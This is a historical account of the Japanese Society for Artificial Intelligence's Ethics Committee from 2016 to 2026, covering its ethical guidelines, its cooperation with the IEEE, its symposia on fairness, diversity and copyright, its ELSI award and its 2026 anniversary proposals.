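In Ema's scheme, research ethics covers researchers' social responsibility and scientific misconduct, and is much the same in every field. AI ethics covers how to develop and govern AI and its social, legal and economic effects, so it needs economists, sociologists, policymakers and others as well as engineers. Ethical AI means AI that itself behaves morally, which raises questions about rights, autonomy and the relationship between people and machines. Ema adapted the scheme from neuroethics, where scholars distinguish the ethics of neuroscience from the neuroscience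 of ethics.

She placed the society's guidelines under research ethics, except for Article 9, which she placed under ethical AI. The guidelines contained little on the area between the two, which is how companies or governments should manage AI.

The two foreign texts dealt mainly with that middle part. The IEEE had published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016. More than 150 people had contributed to its 138 pages, which covered eight topics, including personal data, autonomous weapons and law. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 principles drawn from dozens of earlier documents. Both texts also covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

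Unlike JSAI, the IEEE could also put its principles into practice by writing technical standards. When Shiono, the consultant on the committee, asked whether *Ethically Aligned Design* was binding on researchers, Gal answered "in short no, but in a longer answer, yes", because of these standards. The IEEE was already working on one for dealing with ethical concerns during system design, and was discussing six more.

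Shiono then raised autonomous weapons, which he considered urgent. Gal replied that such weapons already existed and that engineers should bear in mind how others might misuse their work. Citing the society's own article on misuse, she asked whether members should develop this kind of technology even if they could. The panelists disagreed. Some wanted engineers to think about good uses. Others objected that nobody can tell in advance what is good, so researchers should imagine the social effects as best they can and would need some system for assessing possible misuse.

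Cooperation with the IEEE had begun before the session. The spring workshops in Nagoya, Kyoto and Tokyo had brought together 44 people, including 23 academics split almost equally between information science and the humanities and social sciences. The organisers planned to take the participants' comments to an IEEE meeting in Austin, Texas, on 5 and 6 June, to help shape the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*. Some comments were also directly relevant to the society's own guidelines. One scholar in the humanities or social sciences thought the kind of whistleblowing that American engineers encourage would be impossible in Japan, although Article 7 of the guidelines asks members to try to protect people who report misuse. An information scientist wanted the IEEE to separate the ethics that AI should have from the ethics that its developers should have. Ema made a similar distinction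 in Nagoya three weeks after the last workshop.

At the end of the session, the committee confirmed that it would work with both the IEEE and the Future of Life Institute.

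## New chairs, new members and new work, 2018-2026

On 6 August 2018, JSAI posted a greeting from the Ethics Committee's new chair and updated the list of members. Matsuo's successor was probably Hideaki Takeda, a semantic web researcher who had been on the committee from the start. Takeda moderated the committee's public session in June 2019 and announced its new prize there. In January 2020 he represented the society at a symposium that the committee co-organised. A senior member could have done this without being chair, so this evidence is only suggestive. It is unclear who has led the committee since then.

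Arisa Ema was also still a member in February 2021. Naoki Asakawa, an IT journalist at the publisher Nikkei BP, had joined by June 2019. The society's annual reports for fiscal 2024 and 2025 (JSAI 2025; JSAI 2026) apparently still list someone from Nikkei BP and a science fiction writer, possibly Satoshi Hase. It is unclear which of the other 2016 members had left by then. The committee seems to have kept its original mix of researchers and people who write about technology for the public.

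The committee had begun to look beyond research ethics before the chair changed. In August 2017 it announced an online dialogue with citizens through a project called AI Initiative, and JSAI reported on participation the following January. On 5 June 2018 it held a session on AI and security technology, a subject Shiono had called urgent in Nagoya a year earlier. The 2017 guidelines barely covered how governments should manage AI, so it made sense to invite a diplomat. According to JSAI's programme, the guests were Heigo Sato, a professor of international studies at Takushoku University, and Kentaro Minami, a foreign ministry official who worked on the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons.

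### Is AI research free?

The first big event under the new chair was a session called "Is AI research free?", held at the annual conference on 4 June 2019. By then the Japanese government, the IEEE, the OECD and many others had issued principles or held discussions on AI, and the committee wanted to know how researchers should respond. JSAI (2019) published an account of the session.

Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN gave the main talk. He had compiled a list of ethics documents from Japan and abroad, and found that they increasingly discussed fairness, accountability and transparency rather than autonomous AI. He thought that fairness and explanations depended on trust, but that people had to ask whether they were trusting an organisation, a person or the data. He also expected AI to help manage people's data from before birth until death, so he thought users would have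 to think about ethics too.

Five speakers then connected the subject to their own work. Masahiko Osawa of Keio University wanted to build Doraemon, the robot cat, and to turn artefacts from "tools" into "companions". This goal is in tension with the committee's 2016 warning about attachment to chatbots, but the account records no discussion of that risk.

Takako Yoshida of the Tokyo Institute of Technology asked who is responsible when something goes wrong while a person and a robot are acting together, as in partly automated surgery. Masaki Suwa of Omron Sinic X, a company research laboratory, thought that businesses first had to settle questions about relations among people, such as who has the right to keep the data.

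Suwa also raised a problem with insurance, which spreads the cost of misfortunes that nobody can predict. If AI makes these misfortunes easier to predict, insurers may be able to identify the people most likely to need help and exclude them. Better predictions would make the problem worse, so he concluded that social institutions would have to deal with it.

Takeda asked the panel how to balance technical solutions with institutional ones. Ema replied that companies knew fairness mattered, but that society and organisations were structurally unfair. She wanted people to use the debate about AI to re-examine those structures. Asakawa wanted ordinary users to take part from the beginning. Nakagawa gave the example of the trolley problem, in which a vehicle must hit one person or another. He said that in Japan, lawyers and ethicists tend to worry about the dilemma, while engineers try to build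 an AI that can solve it. He had heard that in Germany, engineers see their job as designing a traffic system in which the dilemma never arises.

Nobody seems to have answered the question in the title directly. Ema came closest, by listing things that already steer technology: government policy, resistance from users, a preference for older and more reliable methods, and the trade war of the time. So research can be far from free even if an ethics committee restricts nothing.

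### The AI ELSI Award

At the end of the session, Takeda announced a prize for work on AI's ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI). The committee wanted to honour social activities as well as research papers that showed deep insight into AI and society or had practical influence.

It called for entries on 1 July 2019, extended the deadline to 13 September, and announced its decision on 8 November. The ceremony on 23 November included an invited lecture. The second round opened in August 2021, and JSAI announced the result in February 2022. The third opened on 5 January 2025, but the report on the selection did not appear until 29 May 2026. The judges may have decided much earlier, since JSAI's board had an ELSI item on its agenda in May 2025.

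The award's third round apparently drew eight entries and produced four winners. "Dialogue for Desirable AI" seems to have taken the highest of three grades, and another winning entry involved IBM. Because half the entries won, the prize works more as encouragement than as a selective honour. Eight entries is also few for a society that had 6,085 individual members in March 2026. Still, the award lets the committee support good work without policing bad work, a role it had declined in 2017.

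### Machine learning as "only a tool"

On 9 December 2019 the committee issued a joint statement on machine learning and fairness with two other research groups. These were a machine learning engineering group from the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology and a machine learning theory group from the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers.

According to JSAI's later summary, the researchers said in the statement that machine learning is only a tool that assists human decisions, and that they were working on machine learning that could contribute to fairness. They also acknowledged their responsibility to society and proposed to discuss the subject with more people outside their own communities.

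The first point is hard to reconcile with parts of JSAI's 2017 Ethical Guidelines. In the preamble, JSAI described AI research as aiming for AI with humanlike intelligence that learns and acts autonomously, and in Article 9 it envisaged AI as a possible member of society. The texts are compatible if the statement describes the technology of 2019 and the guidelines describe a hope for the future. But if JSAI wants to build companions, it cannot rely on the "tool" argument for long, and that argument already fits poorly with AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

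It is also a weak defence against complaints about unfairness. A tool can be unfair if its makers trained it on skewed data, and a person who relies on its advice may pass the unfairness on. At the symposium that followed, on 9 January 2020, Toshihiro Kamishima of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology explained how bias gets into data and models, and stressed that developers need to choose suitable data and a suitable purpose.

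More than 300 people, most of them from companies, attended the symposium at Hitotsubashi Hall in Tokyo. Takeda introduced the 2017 guidelines and said it was important to clear up misunderstandings about machine learning. That sounds like the deficit model that Wright criticises. The other speakers went further. Fuyuki Ishikawa, representing the software society, said that developers should ask whether what they are trying to build is appropriate at all. Osamu Sakura of the University of Tokyo doubted that machine learning could easily fit the habits of judgment that evolved to help human communities run smoothly, and he wanted a careful division of labour between people and machines.

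Ema discussed how the principles in the many AI guidelines that organisations had published since 2016 can conflict. Privacy may conflict with safety, and fairness with accuracy. The society's own guidelines have the same problem, because they list duties without ranking them.

The panel distinguished fairness, in the sense of an absence of bias, from equity, which requires a judgment about what is right. It also separated fair procedures from fair results. For example, a company might apply the same hiring rule to everyone and still hire very few women. The panel did not choose between these ideas, but it said developers should not ignore a form of discrimination merely because it is legal or because politicians are not discussing it. This is a stricter standard than Article 3 of the guidelines sets for privacy, where the main duty is to follow the law.

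### Back to diversity

The committee's next symposium, held online on 15 February 2021, was about AI researchers themselves. Ema opened it by linking it to the earlier one on fairness. Yoji Kiyota, who chaired the journal's editorial committee, planned the event after a September 2020 special issue on diversity in the AI research community. JSAI reported that the issue's seven articles covered gender, sexual minorities, nationality and the characters that designers give to AI agents. The last topic was close to the subject of the 2014 cover.

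Takayuki Itoh of Ochanomizu University, a women's university, said that men usually make up 80 to 90 per cent of the students in computing departments. He said many young women were anxious about studying in such departments, which might keep some of them out of the field. Many also preferred to try their first hackathon or programming contest among women. Itoh advised the AI community to approach girls while they were still at school, recruit students from other subjects and maintain women's networks within organisations. He had also come to think that science and engineering employers put women off by concentrating their research jobs in a few places.

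Mayumi Bono of the National Institute of Informatics said that researchers establish themselves in the same years that they might have children. She had held two five-year fixed-term posts and put off having a second child until she had a permanent post. She wanted women to learn about this conflict early and colleagues to support them. Online meetings during the pandemic had helped, because people who could not travel could still take part.

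Takako Hashimoto of Chiba University of Commerce gave figures from the IEEE, which had about 420,000 members. Women made up 13.7 per cent of members worldwide but only 4 per cent in Japan, although some members had not stated their gender. Nine of the 32 directors on the IEEE's board were women. Hashimoto had led the organisation's group for women in engineering, which tries to get more women to apply for prizes and offices.

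The symposium partly answers Wright's complaint that the committee turned away from sexism after its founding. It was held seven years after the cover appeared, and its three talks dealt more with careers than with how researchers depict women. But they did concern the society's own community, which the committee's original mission had left out. Other parts of JSAI apparently continued the work. The society's annual reports list three events between October 2024 and February 2025, including one on LGBTQ+ issues, and a fourth in December 2025 on diversity, equity and inclusion.

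### From copyright to large generative models

The committee held a symposium on AI, creativity and copyright at the 2022 annual conference and published a report on it that June. Its members had already asked in 2016 who owns a model trained on other people's data. The public release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 made the question urgent for many artists.

ChatGPT was released in November 2022. On 25 April 2023, a message about large generative models (systems trained on huge amounts of data to produce text, pictures or other material) appeared on the committee's site. Its title presents it as a message from JSAI as a whole, unlike the draft code of 2016. It is unclear who drafted the message.

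The committee also seems to have consulted people less on the message than it did on the guidelines. Its news list for the ten months before the message shows no draft or call for comments, only a notice on 21 April about a session at the coming conference. Acting quickly was reasonable when millions of people had just started using chatbots, but it meant less of the dialogue that Matsuo had promised in 2017.

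The news list then has no entries for twenty months, until January 2025, although public interest in AI was intense. The committee still existed. It apparently appears in the annual report for fiscal 2024, which began in April of that year, and it had to prepare the third award before calling for entries. The society also supported outside events on related subjects, including one in December 2024 connected with X Dignity, a Keio University project. "Quiet" therefore describes the committee better than "inactive", but its job is public discussion, and it was not doing much of that job if the public heard nothing from it in that time.

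On 30 November 2025 the committee announced a session at the society's joint meeting of study groups. The meeting began the next day and drew 1,372 people, up from 1,005 a year earlier.

### The proposals of June 2026

JSAI turned 40 in 2026. On 13 June, before the general meeting of members on 29 June, the committee's site published proposals to mark the anniversary. The committee probably helped to write them, since they appeared on its site, but others may have contributed. An anniversary task force had apparently existed since July 2024, and in January 2026 the society formed another group for the anniversary, which included people from companies such as NTT and KDDI.

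As with the 2023 message, the committee's news list shows no draft published beforehand. The December 2025 session could have served as a consultation, but one session at a specialist meeting would have reached a much narrower audience than the 2016 online call for comments.

The committee announced no revision of the Ethical Guidelines between August 2021 and June 2026, and neither the message nor the proposals mention the guidelines in their titles. The 2017 version probably still applies, unless one of those two texts amended it. Its preamble states that researchers should keep developing their ethical views as technology and society change, and Matsuo had left room for a revision. Large generative models would be a good reason for one. The guidelines include a duty to respect intellectual property, for instance, but do not explain what this means for someone who trains a model on millions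 of works by other people.
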